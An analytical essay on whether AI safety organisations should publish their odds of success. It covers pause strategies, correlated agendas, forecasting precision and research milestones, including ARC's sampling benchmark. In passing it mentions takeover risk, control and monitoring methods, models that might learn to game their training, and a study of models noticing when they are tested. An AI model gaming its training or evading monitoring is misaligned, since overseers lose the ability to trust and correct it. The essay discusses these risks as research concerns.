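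The sharpest argument about this began on October 31, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), an essay on two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where the race continues. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, would pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, which might be two months or six. They would use that time to research alignment with the help of AIs on the brink of superintelligence, then release a hopefully aligned system just before their rivals caught up.

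Alexander prefers Plan A and wants to keep Plan C as a backup. He criticizes the view that companies, employees and countries must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, whatever everyone else does. He thinks some of its supporters would sacrifice Plan C's chances for an "infinitesimal" improvement in Plan A's. In his account of how opinion changed, Plan A's chances looked "slim" until about 2023 and "better than expected" afterwards. Those words could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 40%.

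A made-up example shows how much this matters. Say there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it happens. A campaign to get safety researchers to quit AI companies would raise the chance of a pause by 2 percentage points, but lower the chance of surviving without one by 1 point, because the companies would have weaker alignment teams.

| | Alignment is likely to work in a race | Alignment is unlikely to work in a race |
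|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without a pause, before the campaign | 60% | 20% |
| Gain from making a pause more likely | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Loss from weakening Plan C | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Net change in the chance of survival | −0.3 points | +0.5 points |

The gain is 2% times the difference between the chance of survival with a pause and the chance without one. The loss is one point times the 88% chance that there is still no pause. Two people who agree about the campaign's effects can therefore disagree about whether to support it, because they give alignment research different odds of success. The people running the research agendas are an obvious source for those odds.

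Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a pause probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes depend on Plan C. He thought alignment under that plan could be anything from "highly doomed" to "super doable". But he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance. If he is right, the loss in the table becomes a gain and both people should support the campaign.

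The numbers also depend on what the campaign is for. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a company moves its staff to alignment and products, then resumes training if the other companies don't follow. Such a pause would probably damage Plan C less than mass resignations would.

Better forecasts would not settle all of the disagreement. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Plan C relies on one group deciding that it is the good side and racing ahead of everyone else, which would be disastrous if every group did it. A better estimate of Plan C's chances does not answer that objection. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepted "some risk" that the leading companies would fail to agree on a pause. A number would help here, because Plan C is a usable backup if that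 risk is 5%, but describes something that probably won't happen if it is 80%.

A year before the dispute, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put numbers on a similar set of plans. He estimated takeover risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. He still concluded that people should mainly work on the situations in between, where a leading company uses a few months' lead for safety work or a small team inside it does what it can. Anyone who thinks international cooperation is more likely than Greenblatt does can change that estimate and see whether the conclusion holds.

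Published odds would make it harder to hold different plans to different standards. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argued that people in AI safety are enthusiastic about enormous efforts to overcome enormous technical difficulties, yet tend to dismiss slowing AI down because it looks hard. Someone who supports ARC at a 10% chance of success but rejects a campaign for a pause because it has only a 10% chance would have to name some other difference, such as cost or side effects.

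People can also narrow such disagreements in private. Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised statements until they were ready to publish *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, and their positions moved much closer together. Few donors have time to do this with every organization they might support.

### Ten agendas and one obstacle

A donor who funds several agendas will want to know the chance that at least one succeeds. If ten agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

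Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle defeats all ten, and that each has a 20% chance if the obstacle isn't there. Every organization can still truthfully publish 10%, because half of 20% is 10%. But the chance of at least one success falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%.

The donor would also spend the next grant differently. An eleventh agenda of the same kind raises the 45% by only about 1 percentage point, and adding more can never raise it above 50%. An agenda with the same 10% chance that doesn't depend on the obstacle adds about 5.5 points. The donor could not tell from ten published figures of 10% whether the agendas shared an obstacle.

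Christiano believes that much of current alignment research faces the same obstacles. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes attempts to influence what models learn from training as promising bets, but "very correlated with one another". These attempts would all fail if sufficiently capable models always learned to do whatever training rewards, however developers arranged the details. He expects methods of monitoring and controlling AI to be highly correlated as well.

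This makes even fairly informative statements hard to combine. According to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. With three approaches at exactly even odds each, the chance that at least one worked would be 87.5% if they were independent and 50% if they all depended on the same thing.

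So an organization should publish its main assumptions alongside its odds, preferably with separate estimates for whether each assumption holds or fails. A donor learns more from "20% if models don't learn to game their training, and close to zero if they do" than from "10%". Planners can do something similar without probabilities. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes what a responsible leading company should do under Plan C, and includes notes on which decisions should change if events depart from the expected scenario.

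### What organizations owe to other people

The arguments so far are about better decisions, but there is also a simpler moral one. A recruit may spend several years of a career on an agenda, and a donor gives money that could have gone elsewhere. If an organization's leaders privately put the chance of success at 10% and let these people assume 50%, the leaders are benefiting from a mistake they could easily correct.

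Bensinger defended this kind of candour when readers criticized him for not showing MIRI's challenge to the companies first. He wanted others to know if his reasoning was flawed, so they could decide how much weight to give his views. He also preferred that people hear MIRI's first impressions and lower their opinion of MIRI if these proved wrong. One critic replied that sharing vague hunches and first impressions also has drawbacks, particularly on important and uncertain questions, and that influential people should polish their work before publishing it.

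The public has an interest too, because people may worry less about AI if they think researchers have the problem under control. MIRI has tried to prevent that impression. Its essay *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) tells a general audience that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Some people in the field fear how the public would react to such messages. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

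An organization can sometimes be candid without giving a number, though. If it writes "we will probably fail, and we think the attempt is worthwhile", it has corrected the worst misunderstanding. The moral argument for publishing the odds is strongest when leaders use a number in their own decisions but withhold it from people making similar decisions.

### Could outsiders work out the odds themselves?

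AI safety organizations know more about their own work than outsiders do, so donors have reason to ask them for odds even if independent forecasters can also provide some. The forecasters' salaries and reputations don't depend on the research agenda, and they can compare it with many others.

Outside forecasters usually lack current information about an organization's research. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains that ARC's agenda had developed considerably over about 15 months, and that the two most recent public discussions of it left out much of what ARC now considered central. A forecaster who had carefully read both in early 2026 would have been estimating the chances of an out-of-date agenda. Insiders who do publish may do so after a delay. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) about a month after writing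 the original for his colleagues.

Insiders also know about failed experiments that nobody wrote up, problems that remain unsolved after several attempts, and any key researcher who is about to leave. They know what they will test next. Christiano could say that a failure of ARC's agenda might well become apparent within 6 to 12 months because he knew what ARC was going to try, which an outsider would have had to guess.

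This is a reason to hear the insiders' odds, though not necessarily to believe them. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Donors can hold safety organizations to the same standard and still learn from their odds. If an organization gives its agenda a 30% chance and an independent panel gives it 3%, a donor can ask what the organization knows that would explain the tenfold difference. The explanation may be an unpublished result, or just the organization's confidence in its own work.

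## The case against publishing the odds

Some people think publishing numbers like these does more harm than good. Most of them have argued about p(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. People in the field often ask one another for their p(doom). Whether a research agenda will succeed is a narrower question, but most of the objections apply to it too.

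### Numbers without a track record

In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with p(doom), because anyone with the same records could check Graunt's figure. Nobody can check ARC's 10% that way, because there is no record of past attempts to explain neural networks automatically, let alone of attempts that had to finish before AI overtook the researchers.

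In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that stating a probability implies expertise. Journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from a senior safety researcher and assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. On this view, the number reflects the researcher's mood, so a hopeful researcher says 30% and a gloomy one says 5% on the same evidence.

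Some prominent people in AI safety decline to give a p(doom) for similar reasons. Neel Nanda told an interviewer that he had little confidence in any answer he could give, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel that putting a probability on the risk was nonsense when leading experts disagree so deeply. He added that the risk was not zero and that people should prepare for it.

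*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) at more length. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and he notes that two people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how things work. He adds that most people have had no training in calibration, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it, which is why he avoids doing so in his own thinking. He thinks the number has become a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

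Yudkowsky's first two objections apply directly to the odds that a research agenda will succeed, though none of the three was talking about the odds of his own research. An agenda's chances depend on how much money and time it gets, and two organizations could both say 10% for opposite reasons.

One reader replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself, since "Death with Dignity" measured humanity's prospects in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure). Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. A safety organization could likewise say that it hopes to double the odds of a good outcome, without stating those odds. But donors need to know the starting point, because doubling odds of 1 to 99 adds about one percentage point to the chance of success, while doubling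 odds of 1 to 9 adds about eight.

A weaker objection is that a unique event can't have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some scholars consider every event unique in some way, so its probability depends on the reference class, the group of similar events a forecaster compares it with. ARC's agenda could be compared with theoretical research programmes that had a deadline, safety agendas from the past decade, or new nonprofits of any kind. Each class would suggest a different success rate, and choosing between them takes judgement. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 10% and 12%, but there is much less reason to distrust the difference between 10% and 60%.

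### How much accuracy rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much information forecasters lose when they replace numbers with words.

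They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the 0% to 100% scale into a few equal bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which reveal only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale that runs from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much rounding worsened the average Brier score.

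| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 15.0% worse | 5.9% worse | 0.5% worse |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 31.4% worse | 11.8% worse | 1.9% worse |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 48.6% worse | 17.8% worse | 3.3% worse |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 0.093 | 562.0% worse | 236.1% worse | 40.4% worse |

The superforecasters' averages look extreme partly because a small error is a large proportion of a score near zero. Their median losses were 142%, 55% and 10%.

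So vague words discard information, even on questions with no obvious formula for the answer, but how much they discard depends on the forecaster's skill. Untrained individuals lost almost nothing when their forecasts were rounded into seven bins. If nobody knows how good an organization is at forecasting, the study supports asking it for "around 10%" instead of "promising", but gives little reason to ask whether the figure is 9% or 11%.

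Even that much may not apply to research agendas. On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't describe forecasts that look several years ahead. Each question also had to be precise enough for a judge to settle. Everyone in the analysis had made at least 25 predictions in a year, whereas the head of a safety organization may make one prediction about its agenda in a decade. The volunteers were predicting elections and wars rather than the success of their own work.

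Publishing odds is also a problem when they are low, as they are likely to be for ambitious agendas. For forecasts between 0% and 14%, rounding to seven bins made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Some of the improvement probably came from correcting people who had said 0% and were wrong. Superforecasters' scores in the same range became 86% worse on average, so fine distinctions between small probabilities can be valuable, but only from people good at making them.

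Donors need to distinguish between small probabilities, but the Brier score gives those differences little weight. If an agenda has a 2% chance of success and its leader says 12%, the leader's expected score gets worse by only 0.01. A donor who believes the estimate will think the agenda is worth six times as much as it is.

### A point, a range or a distribution

People who dislike false precision often suggest a range. The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread recommends "somewhere between X and Y%" for anyone who can't defend a single figure. It also recommends ranges over words like "probably".

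For a donor who has to decide today and can't reconsider, a range adds little. If every value between 0% and 20% is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of success is 10%. A range becomes useful when the donor can stop funding the work later. Suppose two agendas each have a 10% chance of success and cost $5 million a year for three years. The first will produce no useful evidence until the end, so the donor pays the full $15 million. The second depends on an assumption that has an even chance of being true, and researchers can test it in the first year. If it holds, the odds rise to 20%. If not, they fall to zero and the donor stops paying. The second agenda therefore has the same chance of success at an expected cost of $10 million. Publishing only "10%" would leave out this difference, which an organization could convey by writing "10%, but in a year we will probably say either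 0% or 20%."

An organization can also publish how likely it thinks each level of difficulty is, on a scale like the one Chris Olah uses for alignment, along with its chance of success at each level. Donors can then substitute their own view of the difficulty, as in this made-up example.

| Difficulty | Organization's probability | Donor's probability | Chance of success at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
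| Easy | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Moderate | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Very hard | 50% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Overall odds of success | 10% | 5.2% | |

The full table addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that different models can produce the same number, since the donor can see that half of the organization's 10% comes from the possibility that the problem is easy. But the organization has to invent six numbers instead of one, with no better record to support any of them. For small donors, a rough figure and a sentence about the main assumption may be enough. A large funder with staff to question the estimates would get more from the table.

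### What a single probability leaves out

Research seldom succeeds or fails completely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, Nanda said that the hope of fully understanding AI models hadn't really worked out. He saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want, but he then described what the field had already achieved.

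In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of strategy, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether its Claude Sonnet model can tell when it is being tested. In that study, activation steering, a simple technique that changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, was more effective than complex methods. Results like this can make a model safer without bringing researchers close to a complete explanation of it. If Nanda's team had published only its odds of full reverse-engineering, donors could not have taken such results into account.

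Leaving out partial results can change which agenda looks better. Suppose complete success at either of two agendas would lower takeover risk by 6 percentage points. The first has a 10% chance of complete success and produces nothing otherwise. The second has a 5% chance of complete success, but also a 50% chance of a partial result that lowers the risk by 1.2 points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.6 points for the first (10% × 6) and 0.9 points for the second (5% × 6 + 50% × 1.2), even though the second is half as likely to succeed completely.

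An organization can answer this objection by publishing separate odds for the partial result. Christiano did something similar when he estimated ARC's effect on takeover risk and included smaller ways ARC might help. But each additional result gives an organization another way to claim success later, so it would have to define the partial result as carefully as the complete one.

Trained researchers and negative findings are harder to include in such a calculation. A negative finding is most valuable when it shows others what to avoid. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with a simpler method did that for one practical task. Outsiders learned less from MIRI's failed research push, because even Soares was unsure why it had failed. An organization that wants credit for informative failures could say in advance what a failure would rule out.

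### Quotation without the conditions

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the post as a blunder or a marketing ploy, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

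Headlines soon dropped the qualifications attached to the number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept only "more than" in the headline. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) summarized Hubinger as saying that current risks were low and that the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards, but the headline mentioned neither point.

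People also compare estimates of different things. Axios put Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction next to Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include much milder outcomes. Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed estimates from 2% to over 90%, but warned that Holden Karnofsky had answered only "a somewhat related question". Someone copying the list could easily leave out the warning.

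Odds can mislead even when they are quoted accurately. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Critics and AI companies could both misuse published odds. A critic could turn ARC's 10% into "Safety group admits 90% chance of failure". An AI company could cite Christiano's 20–30% chance that existing methods break down as an expert's opinion that they will probably work, and omit his warning that developers may apply them badly. Christiano also put his definition of success in a footnote, which journalists are unlikely to quote.

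Refusing to give a number offers only partial protection, though. Hubinger's phrase "could kill all humans" would have made headlines without a percentage, and Kennedy misunderstood a statement that contained no number. An organization can reduce the risk by putting the event and the deadline in the same sentence as the probability. But it can't control the headline, so an organization that would be badly damaged by a misquotation has a reason to tell the odds to its funders and not to the press.

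### Whether science needs optimists

Accurate odds could also lead too many researchers to choose the same approach. Suppose approach A has a 30% chance of solving a problem and approach B has a 10% chance, independently of A. If every team works on A, the chance of a solution is 30%. If one team works on B instead, and A still has enough people to keep its 30% chance, the chance of a solution rises to 37% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). But the team on B may have chosen it only because they wrongly think it is the better approach. If they learn that B's chance is only 10%, they may switch to A, and the chance of a solution would fall back to 30%. Gmeiner similarly argues in *Research Diversity, Disruptive Science, and Scientific Consensus* that science needs researchers with varied prior beliefs, methods and objectives to advance.

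Medical researchers face a version of this problem. Several studies suggest that they overestimate the chance that a clinical trial will confirm their hypothesis or recruit enough patients. Benjamin and Kimmelman (2016), in *The Research Optimist's Defense*, consider five ways to defend this unrealistic optimism:

- Agnosticism: nobody can assess objectively whether researchers are too optimistic.
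- Skepticism: their statements are hard to interpret, because researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities.
- Contrarianism: unrealistic optimism is beneficial.
- Denialism: oversight neutralizes any effects the optimism has.
- Fatalism: nothing can change the optimism or its effects.

They conclude that all five have some force, but that none is enough to remove the moral concern about unrealistic optimism across a whole research community.

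Agnosticism about the accuracy of published odds is convincing for a single safety organization, since one failure can't show that a stated 30% was too high, but it is less convincing for the field. If 50 organizations each said 30% and only three succeeded, outsiders could be fairly sure that the group had been too optimistic, unless a shared obstacle had caused most of the failures.

A later survey of people running clinical trials gives the skeptics some support. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that some respondents may have been projecting confidence or may have had trouble expressing their beliefs as probabilities. Safety organizations that compete for grants are similarly tempted to sound confident. This is a reason to read their numbers cautiously, but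 their verbal claims have the same problem.

Denialism is weaker in AI safety than in medicine because ethics committees review clinical trials, while a safety nonprofit may answer mainly to its board and one large funder. The tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied also provides evidence against fatalism. One hour of training, given to forecasters chosen at random, substantially improved their Brier scores, and the improvement lasted.

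The remaining argument, contrarianism, concerns approaches A and B and assumes that people won't work on a long shot unless they believe it is likely to succeed. But a researcher can choose B because it adds 7 points to the chance of a solution, while accepting that it will probably fail. A funder can pay for B for the same reason, but needs accurate odds to do so. If B's team claimed 40%, the funder might move people from A to B and lower the overall chance of a solution.

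Optimism can also be reasonable without exaggeration. *Rational Optimism* (Wilson and VanderWeele, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of optimism and argues that at least two can be rational, because they rest on facts about a person's resources or ability to act. A team with rare skills and the freedom to change its plans may have good reason to expect better results than a typical team. Its estimate should already include those advantages, so they can't justify publishing 50% when everything the team knows supports 10%.

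Contrarians can still reply that few people can think this way, and that most would lose heart after a few years of working on something they expected to fail. Christiano is one counterexample, since he returned to lead ARC while giving it a 10% chance of success. The researchers he was trying to hire in the same announcement would also have to accept those odds.

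## The case for checkable milestones in place of overall odds

Even if an organization publishes its overall odds of success, nobody may ever be able to tell whether it succeeded. Some people would therefore rather it publish milestones that outsiders can check within a year or two.

### Why the final outcome is hard to score

Whether AI eventually takes over would be a poor test of Christiano's estimate that ARC's work might cut takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%. If broadly superhuman AI arrives, the chance of no takeover is 80.4% if he is right and 80% if ARC's work is useless, so avoiding a takeover would favour his estimate by a factor of only 1.005. If AI does take over, there may be nobody left to check his estimate.

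An organization's success is also hard to judge when several groups share the credit. An AI company might keep a model under control with one group's monitoring system, another group's interpretability tool and its own training method. Each group could truthfully report that it had helped, but nobody could test what would have happened without its work.

Funders of ambitious science face the same problem. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue that politicians have to decide whether to keep an agency before anyone can measure how often it finds one-in-a-thousand ideas. Patents and papers can be counted sooner, but producing them isn't the purpose of such an agency.

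Even a clear prediction can be hard to check years later. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that covered ten years or more and commissioned a study of their accuracy, but learned little. One 1964 forecast was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was much easier to judge. But a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000 was precise and still hard to judge, because the study found population figures for other years but not for 2000.

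Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities. Muehlhauser also rarely found a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of past trends, so a good record might only have meant that the questions were easy. The forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, neither the researchers nor the funders behind the best-known studies ever checked the results. When some forecasters did better than others, the studies usually couldn't show why.

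Christiano's 10% is better than most of these forecasts because it has a number and a definition of success. It still lacks a baseline and a fixed deadline. A milestone can have both, as well as someone who has promised to check it. But useful milestones may also be hard to state precisely. In Muehlhauser's experience at Open Philanthropy, most of the staff's own forecasts were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible to pin down or would have taken far too much effort.

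### A test that ARC can fail

The usual way to estimate how often a neural network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This method, called sampling, works badly for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

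ARC turned this idea into a standard that it calls the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be a method that uses an explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling, at about the same computing cost. The accuracy of sampling is known exactly:

expected squared error = variance of the outputs / number of samples

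If a network outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, the variance is 0.25. With 10,000 samples, the expected squared error is 0.000025, a typical error of half a percentage point. ARC's method would have to do at least as well in roughly the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times. ARC aims only to match sampling across all networks, because some have little structure to exploit, but it expects to do much better on trained networks.

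Before it adopted this standard, ARC had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress. The first version of the principle allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the method to handle randomly chosen questions about the network. The method must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it works out the answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already observed. ARC has no formal definition of the word, so outsiders can check a method's accuracy and how much computation it uses, but may have to ask ARC whether it counts as mechanistic.

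The first results concern very simple networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random parameters. When the layers are wide, the method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. But a random network has not learned anything. The researchers compare their result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expect the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. In 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on a two-layer network with a trained second layer but had not solved it.

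Small networks are useful tests because they take so little compute to run that anyone can sample one millions of times, get very close to the true average and see whether ARC's estimate was wrong. Nobody could do that for a one-in-10¹⁸ failure in a frontier model, which is the sort of case where the method would be most valuable.

ARC has also opened the test to the public through AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC's methods, which beat sampling on wide networks, break down as the number of layers grows. Entrants receive the parameters of a random network and predict the average activity of its units. Under AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, the score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by 0.1 if the fraction is smaller. Halving the computation therefore improves the score as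 much as halving the squared error, until an entry uses only a tenth of the budget. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

Precise questions can attract outsiders even without a prize. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed a class of neural networks as a test case for one of ARC's conjectures about the limits of interpretability.

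### Obstacles and stopping rules

An organization can also publish the reasons its agenda might fail. In 2025 the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi wrote three posts about obstacles to ARC's plans for finding explanations, using them to notice when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, and estimating the probability of rare events. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, on ARC's own website, Hilton (2025) recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand objections to ARC's vision.

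The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed unsolved problems in its own research in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. ARC's approach can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a network has an explanation, so a counterexample could be a serious obstacle. ARC also noted that some parameters, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess, may have no explanation except that they match an average in the data.

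Publishing objections like these gives donors criticism they would struggle to get elsewhere, from people who know the work well. To turn an obstacle into a milestone, ARC would have to add a date by which it expects to overcome the obstacle and a result that would show it had failed to do so.

With a stopping rule, the organization also announces in advance that it will abandon the agenda if it hasn't achieved a particular result by a particular date. It needs to do this early, because people who have spent years on an agenda can usually find a reason to continue. Christiano's expectation that a failure might well become apparent within 6 to 12 months is not a stopping rule, because he didn't say which result would make ARC stop.

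Stopping rules sometimes end good research. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of success. It has an 80% chance of passing a test in its second year if it is going to succeed, and a 30% chance if it is not.

| Result of the test | Chance of this result | Chance of eventual success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 35% | 23% |
| Fail | 65% | 3% |

If the organization stops after a failure, it avoids the remaining cost 65% of the time, but its overall chance of success falls from 10% to 8%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the donors could do with the money saved. If the agenda is cheap or the benefit would be very large, it might be right to continue after a failure, even with a 3% chance of success.

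### How ARPA-E used its milestones

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) pays for energy research that is too risky for private investors. Its parent, the Department of Energy (2025), describes ARPA-E's milestones as strict and says they let the agency move money quickly to the most promising technologies. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney obtained internal data that show how strict the agency was in practice.

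The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covers the agency's first six years, when the average award was $2.3 million. Each research team agreed on milestones with a programme director before starting work, and the director rated its progress every quarter. Green meant the project was on track, yellow meant it had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed critical milestones and might not recover.

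| What the analysis measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Completed projects that ended early | 25 of 440 (about 6%) |
| Quarterly ratings: green, yellow, red | 55%, 38%, 7% |
| Projects with at least one red quarter | 39% |
| Red projects that were yellow or green a quarter later | 34% |
| Projects with at least one milestone added or deleted | at least 45% |

Missing milestones did matter, since all but three of the projects that ended early finished on red. But most projects that got into serious trouble kept going, and directors changed milestones far more often than they ended projects. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and could then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. Directors could also make later milestones harder if a team met one easily. On average, projects also received an extra $0.2 million and an extra half year.

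The National Academies committee approved of this flexibility. If the agency had automatically ended every project after two red quarters in a row, it might have lost good research because a lead scientist was ill for a few months.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E staff often revised projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term research outputs than others that ended up a similar size. Staff may have been good at spotting weaker projects, but the cuts could also have disrupted the work. ARPA-E didn't choose at random which projects to cut, so the data can't separate these explanations or show how the same projects would have done without milestones.

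ARPA-E's directors were technical experts who controlled the budget and met the researchers at least once a quarter. A safety organization that publishes its own milestones may have nobody in that role. If it revises half of its milestones, small donors won't know whether it has learned something or is hiding a failure, unless it keeps the old versions online and explains each change.

Some research may also be a poor fit for milestones. Azoulay and colleagues think milestones suit missions with measurable goals and sub-goals, and give "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" as an example of a goal that nobody can practically measure. They also cite a study in which biomedical scientists who were free to change direction published more high-impact papers than similar scientists with grants for predefined aims. Wentworth's exploratory work on agency resembles this open-ended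 research, while ARC's work on sampling has become easier to measure.

### A theory of change with dates

Winer listed what ARC needs for its plan to work: estimators that work for many types of network, tools that detect structure as training adds it, a way to deal with real-world data, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for. The next table turns part of this list into milestones and adds adoption by an AI company. The tests, dates and probabilities are invented, though the first four probabilities multiply to roughly Christiano's 10%.

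| Due | Milestone | Chance if the earlier ones are met | Chance of meeting all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Beat sampling on deep random networks | 70% | 70% |
| End of 2027 | Beat sampling on a small trained network, with an explanation that costs no more to find than the training did | 50% | 35% |
| End of 2028 | Do the same for a language model trained on real text | 50% | 17.5% |
| End of 2029 | Correctly estimate the rate of a planted failure too rare for sampling to find | 60% | 10.5% |
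| End of 2030 | A leading AI company uses the estimates to train its best model | 40% | 4.2% |

Each probability is conditional on the organization having met the earlier milestones. If ARC met the first one, its chance of meeting all of the first four would rise from 10.5% to 15%, and if it then met the second, to 30%. A donor can also change a single row. Someone who thinks AI companies are twice as likely to adopt the tool as estimated would double the final figure to 8.4%.

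Multiplying the odds of each step makes sense only if every step is necessary. The Alignment Research Center points out that in its own diagram of subproblems, sometimes all of them must be solved and sometimes one is enough. If there were two independent ways to reach the third milestone, each with a 30% chance, the chance of reaching it would be 51% (1 − 0.7²), but someone who treated both as necessary would calculate 9%.

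Small errors in the individual probabilities also compound. If all five probabilities are 10 percentage points too high, the true chance of meeting every milestone is 1.4%. If they are all 10 points too low, it is 10.1%, about seven times as large.

The organization may also never be able to score most of its later forecasts. It can test the fifth only if the first four milestones are met, which has a 10.5% chance. With these numbers, it would score only 2.3 of its five forecasts on average.

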